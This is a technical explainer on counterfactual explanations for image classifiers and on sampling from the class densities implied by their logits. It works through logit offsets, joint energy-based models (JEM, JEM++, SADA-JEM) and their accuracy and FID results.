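# Generating Counterfactuals by Sampling from a Classifier's Implied Class Densities

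## Classifiers, counterfactual explanations and the three distributions involved

A classifier is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes an input and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of classes. A counterfactual explanation of one of its outputs is an altered version of the input that the classifier would put in a different class. For example, suppose a network classifies a scanned handwritten digit as a 9. One way to find an image it would classify as a 7 is to change that particular 9 until the output changes to 7. Another is to sample new images from the distribution of 7s implied by the network's raw outputs, without using the original 9. Either method may produce a clean 7, something like television static, or an image that any human reader would still call a 9, and each result needs careful interpretation to determine what it shows about the network.

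Researchers usually try such methods first on MNIST, a collection of grey-scale digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so that an image x is a list of 784 numbers. The network turns this list into ten raw scores, one per digit. These scores are the logits, written f(x)[y] for class y, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

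p_θ(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′])

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits of 5 for "9", 3 for "4" and 2 for "7". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which sum to 175.9, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. To make the network classify this image as a 7, one has to change the pixels so that the logit for 7 is the largest of the three.

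### The basic search and its adversarial twin

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed doing this by optimisation. They had people in mind more than digits: an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. Their method holds the network fixed and adjusts the input. In the form that is now common, it looks for the x′ that minimises

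loss(f(x′), y⁺) + λ · d(x, x′)

where x is the factual (the input to be explained), y⁺ is the target class, and d is a distance. The loss is small when the network gives the target class a high probability, and λ sets the price of moving away from the factual. Gradient descent does the work, since one can compute how the loss changes with each pixel. (In the original paper λ multiplies the prediction loss instead, and the search raises it until the output is close enough to the target. A large λ there means the opposite of a large λ here.)

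The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 or 1. With plain squared distance, the search returned inputs that received the requested grade but matched no real student, because their race was 0.3 or −0.4. Forcing race to be 0 or 1, and scaling each change by how much that feature varies in the data, gave usable answers. For example, one student would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. Images are harder to fix this way, because the search can return static even when every pixel stays within its legal range.

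The same minimisation also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In a well-known case, a network classified a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks that goes too far, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that was never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since for any 3 there is some nearest image that really is a 9. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual should be as close to the factual as possible, while an attack that strays somewhat further still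 works.

The distinction between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples seems right, but it is harder to maintain for images than one might hope. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, still describe standard gradient-based searches on images as prone to producing adversarial examples. Freiesleben's explanation is that real images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart in that space. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely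 to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's outputs for such inputs are unreliable.

That is one of several accounts. Freiesleben also reports the view that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people don't use. If so, faint static that makes the network classify a 9 as a 7 would be evidence of what the network relies on, and not exactly a malfunction. An ugly counterfactual therefore doesn't by itself show that the search went wrong.

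### Starting from noise instead of from a 9

The other route needs a density over images, which is high where images are common, low where they are rare, and integrates to one over all possible images. Softmax gives p(y|x), the probability of each digit given an image, whereas the density p(x|y) describes which images are common for a given digit. Any density that is nowhere zero has the form exp(−E(x))/Z, where the energy E is a score that is low where the density is high, and Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Computing Z is infeasible for a deep network, but a sampler can work without it. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) proposed treating the negative of a class's logit as its energy, which makes exp(f(x)[7]) an unnormalised density over 7s.

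To sample from the classifier's implied density for 7s, one typically starts with random pixels and repeatedly takes a small gradient step that raises the logit for 7, adding a little random noise each time. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If it works, the final image is a typical 7 according to the network's outputs.

Such an image is similar to a counterfactual but not quite one, because it is sampled from noise without reference to a particular factual. It may share nothing with the 9 in question. Wachter and colleagues also start their searches from random values, but their distance term pulls each search toward one particular factual.

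When a counterfactual is not close to the original input, it can be hard to tell which differences affected the decision. Freiesleben describes a refused loan applicant who is given, as an explanation, a successful alternative that also differs in gender. Gender made no difference to the model's decision, but the applicant will naturally take it for a cause. Similarly, a 7 sampled from noise differs from any given 9 in slant, stroke width and position as well as in the loop at the top, and we can't tell from the sample which of these mattered.

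A sample generated from noise also doesn't support a causal claim about the world. The ordinary counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues don't either, because they use no causal model and treat the input variables as if they were independent. They do show that changing certain inputs and leaving the rest alone changes the classifier's output. A sample from noise can't show this, because there is no original input to compare it with.

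### What a sample is a sample of

When a sampled 7 looks good or bad, three distributions could be responsible.

- The data class density, p(x|y), is the true distribution of inputs in a class: the 7s that people actually write. We know it only through examples.
- The implied class density, p_θ(x|y), is proportional to exp(f(x)[y]). The logits define it completely, up to the constant Z, whether or not it resembles anything people write.
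- The sampler's distribution is whatever the procedure in fact returns, given its starting points, step size, noise and number of steps.

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) distinguished the same three distributions for networks trained directly as energy functions on unlabelled images, and found a large difference between the last two. Short sampling runs gave realistic images, but only because they stopped early. When the chains ran longer, the images from all the earlier models examined became oversaturated and unrealistic, which means that those models' densities placed most of their probability on unrealistic images. A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), deliberately uses short runs to generate images and describes the result as "a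 wrong sampler of a wrong model" that nonetheless produces realistic images. *EBM Life Cycle* (2022) warns that people sometimes mistake successful image synthesis for successful density estimation.

It can also be a mistake to blame the density for a poor sample, because the chain may have been too short or got stuck. In theory, SGLD draws from the implied class density only as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) state this condition in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, but say that the bias from a small finite step size is negligible in practice. That may be true, but the results of Nijkamp and colleagues are a good reason not to assume that the bias from a finite number of steps is negligible too.

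In high dimensions, a point can also have high density and still be nearly impossible to draw, as Grathwohl and colleagues point out. For example, a standard normal distribution over 784 numbers has its highest density where every number is zero, yet almost every sample lies about 28 units from that peak, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the peak. An optimiser that climbs to the highest logit for 7 can therefore arrive at an image that a correct sampler would almost never return.

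### Plausible, and faithful to what?

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it follows the data class density of the target class, and faithful if it follows the implied class density. Loosely, a plausible 7 is consistent with the 7s people write, and a faithful 7 is consistent with what the network has learned about 7s. The two definitions nearly coincide when the network's implied class density is close to the data class density.

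The definitions are hard to apply cleanly. "Follows a distribution" describes a procedure that produces many images, but a user usually has only one. In the companion post *ECCCos from the Black Box*, Altmeyer (2024) concedes that the definition of faithfulness needs refining because it doesn't specify what probability is high enough. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) restate both properties as falling within the relevant distribution with probability 1 − δ, for a small δ. This helps a little, but someone still has to choose what counts as within the distribution. It seems best to treat both properties as matters of degree.

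Terminology is a bigger problem, because other authors use "faithful" for nearly the opposite property. In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) call counterfactuals faithful when they are not outliers and lie near dense regions of the data, which is plausibility in the sense above. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) adopt the model-based sense from Altmeyer and colleagues and list realism separately. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) combine the two senses by requiring a faithful counterfactual to be a realistic image and to result from a change in the direction to which the classifier's decision is most sensitive.

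These words have other meanings in wider explainability research. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausible" for an explanation that convinces people and "faithful" for one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. An image can be consistent with the implied class density without being much help in understanding that process. "Faithful to the model" and "faithful to the data" are clumsier than "faithful", but they at least distinguish the density-based senses.

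### One 9 and three sevens

An experiment by Altmeyer and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They trained a simple network on MNIST to a test accuracy above 90%, without making it robust against adversarial examples. Then they used three published methods to turn one correctly classified 9 into a 7.

The basic search of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and colleagues drops the distance penalty and greedily alters pixels until the network is confident, which assumes that its confidence is well calibrated. This network's confidence was poorly calibrated, and the result looked like an adversarial example. The third method, REVISE, searches the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, a separate generative network that has learned to turn such codes into realistic digits. The image REVISE produced looked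 much more like a proper 7.

The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so a rule that accepts whatever the classifier accepts would keep them all. This is because the softmax formula compares classes for one image, not one image with another. With two classes, logits of 8 for "7" and 2 for "9" give a probability of 99.8% for the 7. Logits of 20 and 14 give the same probability, but the implied class density for 7 is about 160,000 times higher at an image with those logits.

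Altmeyer expects most people to pick the REVISE image to show an audience, and he argues that this leads them to trust an untrustworthy model. The network classifies this realistic image as a 7, which shows that it has learned something about what 7s look like. But it classifies the other two images as 7s just as readily, and they remain evidence against it. One example from one fragile network can't show how often methods disagree this badly, but it does show that the prediction alone can't determine which explanation to believe.

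The ugly images are not necessarily the faithful ones, because the basic search can stop soon after 7 becomes the most probable class, wherever the image lies in the implied class density. What someone needs also depends on the purpose. A refused loan applicant has little use for advice that describes no real borrower, whereas an engineer checking the network would want to see the near-identical 9. The engineer can't tell from the REVISE image how much of the 7 came from the classifier and how much from the autoencoder.

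## Reading a class density off the logits, and what ordinary training leaves undetermined

Grathwohl and colleagues derive the implied class density from a joint density over images and labels, in which each logit is the log of an unnormalised probability:

p_θ(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Here Z is the integral of exp(f(x)[y]) over all possible images, added up over the labels. The rest follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Adding up the joint density over the labels gives the density of an image regardless of its class:

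p_θ(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z = exp(LSE(f(x))) / Z

LSE stands for log-sum-exp, the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. For the image with logits 5, 3 and 2 in the earlier example, the exponentials sum to 175.9, so LSE is about 5.17. LSE always exceeds the largest logit, but only slightly when the prediction is confident.

To get the implied class density, let Z_y be the integral of exp(f(x)[y]) for one class alone. The model's overall probability for that class is Z_y / Z, and dividing the joint density by it gives

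p_θ(x|y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z_y

Dividing the joint density instead by p_θ(x) cancels Z and leaves the softmax formula, so the classifier's predictions are unchanged. Researchers still use the derivation in this form. For example, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* to compare networks with human vision.

The idea has a predecessor. Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already read a set of class densities off a classifier, and Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, developed the approach. In their version each class has a separate density,

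p(x|y) = exp(f(x)[y]) · q(x) / Z_y

where q is a reference distribution common to all classes, such as Gaussian noise, and Z_y now includes q. Turning these densities back into a classifier requires the frequency of each class and the constants Z_y, which are infeasible to compute. Grathwohl and colleagues put one Z under all pairs of image and label. The logits then fix the class frequencies too, and softmax follows without further parameters.

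Xie and colleagues show that the unknown quantities in the class-wise model combine into one bias per class, and ordinary classifier training can estimate these biases. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they say that the model can't be used to compute p(y|x) at all. Their objection does hold for a model fitted only to the images within each class, because nothing in that training determines the biases.

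### Adding the same function to every logit

Suppose we add the same function c(x), which can be any function of the image, to all ten logits. Each exponential in the softmax formula gains the factor exp(c(x)), which cancels between numerator and denominator, so the class probabilities stay the same. The implied class density gains the same factor, but nothing cancels it, so the density changes. The exception is when c(x) is the same for all images, because Z then absorbs the factor.

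Dai and colleagues pointed out this freedom in 2014. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes it as an extra degree of freedom in softmax, and *ZeroPoint* (2026) calls it "gauge freedom", a term from physics. Grathwohl and colleagues used the common level of the logits, which does not affect ordinary classification, to represent the density of the input.

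The implied class density for 7 can be any density r(x) that is nowhere zero. Setting c(x) = log r(x) − f(x)[7] makes it exactly r. A network could therefore classify every digit just as before while samples from its implied density for 7s were almost all 3s. The same choice of c(x) also settles the other nine densities, because the differences between logits stay fixed. Labels therefore constrain the ratio of one class density to another at each image, up to a constant. They leave p(x), how common the image is overall, undetermined, which is why Grathwohl and colleagues add a training term for it.

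Such offsets can be built into real networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a standard image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlight the upper left corner of the picture when they are meant to locate a soccer ball, while those computed from its softmax outputs are unchanged.

### One classifier, three pairs of logits

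A one-dimensional example shows how much can go wrong. Inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes: "low", with the normal distribution N(−1, 1), and "high", with N(+1, 1). The log of the ratio of the two densities at x works out to 2x, so the correct probability of "high" is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). Any pair of logits that differ by 2x gives this answer. Here are three such pairs:

| Name | Logits for "low" and "high" | Logits at x = 0.5 | Implied class densities | Implied ratio of "high" to "low" |
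|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | −x and x | −0.5 and 0.5 | none | none |
| true | −x − x²/2 and x − x²/2 | −0.625 and 0.375 | N(−1, 1) and N(+1, 1) | 1 to 1 |
| shifted | −x − (x−5)²/2 and x − (x−5)²/2 | −10.625 and −9.625 | N(4, 1) and N(6, 1) | e¹⁰ to 1 |

All three give "high" a probability of 73% at x = 0.5, and they agree exactly at every other x, so no test on labelled data could distinguish them.

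The plain pair defines no density on the real line. exp(x) grows without limit as x increases, and exp(−x) grows without limit as x decreases, so neither has a finite integral. Restricting x to a bounded range, as valid pixel values do for images, makes the integrals finite but hardly improves the samples. If x is restricted to the range from −10 to 10, about 63% of the implied density for "high" lies within one unit of the upper limit.

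Completing the square gives the other two rows. For the true pair, −x − x²/2 equals −(x+1)²/2 + 1/2, and x − x²/2 equals −(x−1)²/2 + 1/2. These are the logs of the correct bell curves, up to the same constant. The shifted pair becomes −(x−4)²/2 − 4.5 and −(x−6)²/2 + 5.5. These curves are centered at 4 and 6, and their constants differ by 10, so under the model "high" is about 22,000 times as common as "low".

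This lopsided ratio keeps the shifted pair's predictions correct. If the classes were equally common, bell curves at 4 and 6 would put the boundary at 5. But at x = 0 the curve for "low" is e¹⁰ times higher than the curve for "high", which exactly cancels the e¹⁰ ratio in favour of "high", so the boundary is correctly at x = 0. Oddly, the same classifier labels a typical sample from the implied density for "low", at x = 4, as "high" with 99.97% probability.

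In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) assume that classes are equally probable, and so use the same constant in every implied class density. Equal class frequencies in the data don't guarantee equal constants, as the shifted pair shows. Their analysis still holds because it mostly uses gradients with respect to the image, which don't depend on the constants.

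The reference distribution q(x) of Xie and colleagues is an offset, because multiplying by q(x) is the same as adding log q(x) to every logit. If we start with the plain pair, a reference of N(0, 1) gives the true pair and N(5, 1) gives the shifted pair. A Gaussian reference makes the densities integrable, and Xie and colleagues say they would not be integrable without it. But N(0, 1) gives the right densities here only because it happens to suit these two classes.

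### What settles the offset in practice

Nobody chooses c(x) when training an ordinary classifier, but the trained network still outputs definite logits. The standard training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y|x) for the correct label y. Its derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus one for the correct class. With probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% and the correct label "9", the derivatives are about −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. They sum to zero, as *The Z-loss* (2016) notes for the general case, so the loss gradient does not directly raise or lower the common level of the logits. Training can still change that level indirectly, because all images share the same weights and a step made for one image changes the logits of others.

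*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) analyses how training changes the last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the image's features plus a bias. Adding the same number to a feature's weights for all the classes doesn't change any prediction. As a result, in idealised training with infinitely small steps, the sum of those weights over the classes stays at its starting value. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, makes the sum decay exponentially to zero, whatever the data. The calculated sums matched the measured ones almost perfectly in VGG-16, a relative of VGG19, trained on a set of small photographs.

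The decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used for one of their networks, the sums take about 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of their starting values, so the random initial weights may still influence the offset when training ends.

Kunin and colleagues don't discuss implied densities, so what follows is an inference. An image's average logit depends on the last layer only through these sums and the sum of the biases. As they approach zero, the average logit should approach zero for every image. Each logit then equals the log probability of its class minus the average log probability over all classes, and LSE equals minus that average. In that limit p_θ(x) depends only on the class probabilities. It is highest where the network gives some classes probabilities close to zero, whether or not such images are common. In the one-dimensional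 example, the zero-average logits are the plain pair, which defines no density.

The architecture also limits which logits a classifier can produce. A linear classifier can't produce the −x²/2 that the true pair needs. Networks built from rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, have logits made of linear pieces, so they can only approximate this curve over a limited range.

*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) reports a drift of this kind in a language model with four billion parameters. During further training that mixed in the logits of a weaker model, the average logit fell by 66%, from 2.87 to 0.97, while the spread of the logits around their average changed by less than 1%. The paper's explanation is that cross-entropy does not restore the average, so optimiser noise and weight decay can move it. The role of noise looks doubtful for plain stochastic gradient descent, because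 Kunin and colleagues show that the random variation between batches also has no component along the common shift of the last-layer weights. But the language model was trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and can break that balance. The figures are averages over 200 examples, and if every input's logits fell by the same amount, the implied densities wouldn't have changed.

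*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposes LSE as a score for spotting inputs unlike the training data, argues to the contrary that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training inputs and so raises their LSE. This is partly right. If we take a small gradient step directly on the logits of one image, LSE changes in proportion to p(y|x) minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, where y is the correct label. This difference is never negative when the network already ranks the correct class first. In the example with 84%, 11% and 4%, it is about 0.12.

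However, the increase comes from spreading the logits apart, which also makes the prediction more confident. The step doesn't change their average, and no term in the loss lowers LSE on images outside the training set. This tendency of training is therefore not enough to show that p_θ(x) resembles the data once training is finished.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested a ResNet, another common type of image classifier, with 78% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added random noise to real photographs and compared the logits before and after, which gives the ratio of the implied class densities without requiring Z. On average, the noisy versions had the higher density. This is evidence that ordinary training alone does not make the implied density accurate.

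The density still carried some information. When Srinivas and Fleuret adjusted random inputs to raise the logit of a chosen class, a separately trained classifier assigned 59% of the results to that class, although none looked realistic. Some of this agreement probably comes from the differences between logits, which training does constrain. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that ordinary training also aligns the density with the data to some extent. They don't settle why, but suggest that gradient descent may tend to find networks whose outputs change gently with the input.

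### Raising a class probability and raising a class density

Anyone who wants to turn noise or a 9 into a 7 by small gradient steps can climb either of two quantities. Their gradients with respect to the image are

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇f(x)[y] − ∇LSE(f(x))

∇ log p_θ(x|y) = ∇f(x)[y]

Z_y is missing from the lower line because it doesn't depend on the image. The gradient of LSE is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Gradient ascent on the class probability therefore raises the target's logit and lowers the others, especially those of the most likely classes. Gradient ascent on the class density raises the target's logit without regard to the other classes.

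Adding an offset c(x) leaves the gradient of the class probability unchanged and adds ∇c(x) to the gradient of the class density. So the class probability is safer for finding out what the classifier decides, but only the class density can provide information about whether the image is typical. Even the class probability's gradient can be unstable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a ripple too faint to affect the loss noticeably can change its gradient drastically if the ripple is fine enough.

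A class's probability can rise while its logit falls. Suppose the logits for "9", "4" and "7" are 5, 3 and 2, and some change to the pixels turns them into −4, −5 and 0. The probability of 7 rises from 4% to about 98% because the other two logits fall much further than the logit for 7. But that logit still falls from 2 to 0, so the implied density for 7s at the changed image is about a seventh of what it was at the original.

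A better offset wouldn't remove the problem, because it also occurs with the true pair, whose densities are exactly right. At x = 1, the peak of the "high" class, the probability of "high" is 88%. Moving to x = 4 raises it to 99.97% but lowers the density by a factor of 90. The probability keeps rising with x, because a larger x is always stronger evidence against "low".

Practitioners encountered this problem early. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) generates a representative image for a class by maximising its logit minus a penalty on the squared size of the image. It uses the logit rather than the class probability because an optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores, and images made that way were less clear. With the penalty, the procedure finds a peak of the class density that Dai and colleagues later defined with a Gaussian reference. Grathwohl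 and colleagues show the failure on an ordinary classifier of small photographs. They started from noise and raised the probability of "car" above 90%, but the result was still unstructured noise.

### Goemaere's zero

A short demonstration by Goemaere, in *Classifiers as generators*, makes the same contrast on handwritten digits. Starting from random pixels and minimising the cross-entropy for "0" gives an image that the network classifies as a zero with 99.9% certainty and that doesn't look like one. Written in logits, that loss is −f(x)[0] + LSE, and Goemaere observes that the LSE term discourages images with a high p_θ(x). The proposed remedy is to flip its sign and minimise

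−f(x)[0] − LSE(f(x))

The result is a somewhat recognisable zero. Using f(x)[y] = log p(y|x) + LSE, we can compare the three objectives directly:

- Climbing the class probability maximises log p(y|x).
- Climbing the implied class density maximises log p(y|x) + LSE.
- Goemaere's loss maximises log p(y|x) + 2·LSE.

The new loss therefore counts the density of the image twice and targets neither the class probability nor the class density. With the true pair and "high" as the target, it settles at about x = 0.84, fairly close to the class density's peak at x = 1, but the first steps can be quite wrong. For an image with logits of 5, 3 and 2 and the target "7", the loss weights the gradient of the logit for 9 by 0.84 and that for 7 by 1.04, so it pulls towards 9 almost as heavily as towards 7. Once the target class dominates, LSE nearly equals the target logit, and following the loss is much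 like climbing that logit with steps twice as large.

Goemaere also claims that an ordinary classifier models p(x) without further training, arguing that the last layer scores each class independently, so an image rejected for every class must lie outside the data. But no fixed score marks a rejection. Adding the same function to every score shifts them all without changing any prediction, and *ZeroPoint* makes this point about systems that refuse to answer when the lowest energy exceeds a threshold. With the shifted pair and "low" as the target, minimizing Goemaere's loss ends near x = 5, which the classifier labels "high" with more than 99.99% probability.

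The recognisable zero suggests that this network's offset was not as bad as that, but it is only one image of one digit. Goemaere adds that the method works well only in networks with smooth gradients, and recommends replacing rectified linear units and max-pooling with smoother alternatives. These architectural choices can affect the offset as well as the gradient ascent. Minimising −f(x)[0] alone on the same network would show whether the extra LSE term helped.

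## Training a classifier to model its inputs as well

Labels can't determine the logit offset, so Grathwohl and colleagues give training a second aim: the network must also assign a high density to the training images. They call the result a joint energy-based model (JEM). It has the architecture of an ordinary classifier, and its class probabilities still come from softmax. For each image x with label y, training tries to maximise

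log p_θ(x, y) = log p_θ(y|x) + log p_θ(x)

The first term is the negative of the usual cross-entropy and can be computed exactly. The second term contains the constant Z, so its gradient has to be estimated by sampling.

Grathwohl and colleagues also tried splitting the joint density into log p_θ(x|y) + log p(y), which looks more natural for generating samples of a given class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this split reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 30.1%. It also worsened the images, raising their Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 38.4 to 61.8. FID compares real and generated images in the feature space of a fixed network, and lower is better. The advantage of the first split is that sampling errors affect only the density term, while the classification term keeps an exact gradient.

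### Raising the data and lowering the samples

Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, derive the gradient of the density term step by step. Since log p_θ(x) equals LSE(f(x)) − log Z, the only difficulty is the gradient of log Z with respect to the weights. Differentiating log Z gives the average gradient of LSE over images drawn from the model's own density, so

∇ log p_θ(x) = ∇LSE(f(x)) − average of ∇LSE(f(x′)) over x′ drawn from p_θ

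Each update therefore raises LSE on real images, which lowers their energy, and does the opposite on images the model currently generates. If the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, the two effects cancel on average.

The one-dimensional example shows how this determines the offset. Each value of a gives a pair of logits, −x − (x−a)²/2 and x − (x−a)²/2, with a = 0 giving the true pair and a = 5 the shifted pair. Cross-entropy has no gradient with respect to a, because a doesn't affect the class probabilities. The gradient of the density term, averaged over the data, is the mean of the data minus the mean of the model's samples.

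The data have a mean of 0. At a = 5, nearly all the samples come from the bell curve for "high" and their mean is about 6, so the gradient is about −6 and pushes a down. At a = 1, the sample mean is still about 1.76. The gradient is zero only at a = 0, where both class densities are right. Nobody can calculate this mean directly for a deep network, so training has to generate samples.

### The algorithm

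One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Take starting images from the replay buffer, a store of 10,000 earlier samples. Each start has a 5% chance of being fresh random noise instead.
3. Put each of these images through 20 steps of SGLD that raise its LSE.
4. Compute the generative loss: the average LSE of the samples minus the average LSE of the photographs.
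5. Add the two losses, update the weights, and return the samples to the buffer.

The pseudocode in the original paper swaps the two terms of the generative loss. Minimising the loss as printed would lower the density the classifier assigns to the photographs.

The buffer saves computation. One sampling step takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier. When Grathwohl and colleagues started every chain from noise, they needed at least 80 steps per update for reasonably stable training, and those runs still diverged eventually. Continuing old chains reduced this to 20 steps but made training somewhat less stable. With a 5% chance of restarting each round, a chain lasts 20 rounds on average, or 400 steps.

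Song and Kingma warn that chains too short to converge bias the gradient, so the trained model may not capture the data. Grathwohl and colleagues found that in their CIFAR-10 runs, young chains almost always showed frogs and old chains almost always showed cars. A converged sampler would produce both at any age. The buffer holds chains of many ages, so it could contain a reasonable mix of classes even if no single chain was sampling properly from p_θ(x).

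### Why training samples from all classes together

The algorithm samples from p_θ(x), with no class specified. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried choosing a class at random, sampling from p_θ(x|y) by raising that class's logit, and then discarding the label. This changed how they drew the samples but not the objective, so it is a different experiment from the one that ended at 30.1%. They report that people would find the class-wise samples more appealing, but they chose to sample from p_θ(x) because it gave higher accuracy, 92.9% against 91.2%.

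In theory, the two methods should give the same images if the chains converge and the classes are drawn with the model's own frequencies. So the difference in accuracy, which Grathwohl and colleagues don't explain, probably comes from the short chains or from a mismatch in the frequencies.

The choice matters less than it might seem for generating an image of a particular class, such as a 7, because the implied class density is proportional to p_θ(y|x) times p_θ(x), and JEM trains both factors. But training never compares samples from one class with real images of that class, so a fault in that class's density can go unnoticed for longer.

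### The 2019 results

The original JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same kind of network with ordinary training reached 95.8%. Most of this 2.9-point gap comes from removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the current batch. Grathwohl and colleagues removed it so that the output for one image would not depend on the others, and this alone lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 93.6%. The generative term, which trains the network to model its inputs, accounts for only about 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 2 points, from 74.2% to 72.2%.

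The FID of 38.4 was respectable for a network that also classified well. Earlier models that did both jobs had FIDs between 37.9 and 48.9, but the most accurate of them classified only 70.3% of the images correctly. Dedicated image generators of the time scored about 25. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that their models regularly diverged during training and that they had to restart them with other settings.

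### Repairing the sampler: JEM++

Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, found that the official JEM code regularly diverged before epoch 60, an epoch being one pass through the training set. When it did, the sampler was producing images with extreme pixel values. They made four changes:

- They limit how far each pixel's gradient can move it in one sampling step.
- They reuse part of the computation. A change to the pixels acts on the network only through its first layer, so they calculate the gradient down to that layer once, hold it fixed, and make several cheap pixel updates with it.
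- They start new chains from a bell curve fitted to the training images of each class, in place of uniform noise.
- They restore batch normalisation. It fails when a batch mixes photographs with noise, because the two have very different statistics, but the new starting images are similar enough to photographs for it to work.

With ten full gradient calculations, each followed by five updates that needed less computation, accuracy rose to 93.5% and an epoch took 20 minutes, down from 30. With twenty full calculations, accuracy was 94.1%, but an epoch took slightly longer than with the original JEM.

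The samples hardly improved, with an FID of 37.1 in the faster setting and 38.0 in the slower one. When Yang and Ji removed both the new starting images and batch normalisation, FID improved to 35.1, although that run diverged at epoch 28 with an accuracy of 88.6%. They also found that accuracy and image quality improved together for about 100 epochs, after which further gains in accuracy made the images worse. The changes therefore made JEM faster, more accurate and more stable, but something else was keeping the images poor.

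### Repairing the data: SADA-JEM

The training images were a large part of the answer. Classifier training usually includes data augmentation, in which photographs are randomly flipped, padded and cropped so that the network learns to ignore such changes. JEM used the augmented photographs for both terms of its objective. Its density therefore modeled padded and cropped photographs, and its samples showed the effects of padding and cropping.

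Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, kept augmentation for the classification term and used unaltered photographs for the density term. They also replaced the optimiser with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. It favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. They call the combination SADA-JEM, and tested the parts separately with ten sampling steps:

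| Training method | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| JEM++ | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ with sharpness-aware minimisation | 94.1% | 36.6 |
| JEM++ with unaltered photographs in the density term | 93.6% | 12.9 |
| Both changes (SADA-JEM) | 96.0% | 11.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the images comes from training on unaltered photographs. The earlier models' samples looked poor largely because they accurately reflected the altered photographs those models were trained on. Someone who saw only the samples could easily have blamed the sampler or the network, and Yang and Ji had spent most of their effort on the sampler.

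SADA-JEM reached its best FID, 9.41, with only five sampling steps, at an accuracy of 95.5%. With twenty steps, accuracy rose to 96.1% but FID worsened to 13.1. The worse FID is odd if one expects more steps to improve sampling. Yang and colleagues compare this result to an earlier finding that long sampling chains settle on peaks of the density, where images look saturated.

They also set the sampler's noise to zero. Without noise, SGLD is plain gradient ascent, so the gradient formula above, which assumes samples from p_θ, no longer strictly justifies the updates. A low FID then shows that the procedure as a whole makes realistic images, but it is weaker evidence about the implied density than it would be with a proper sampler.

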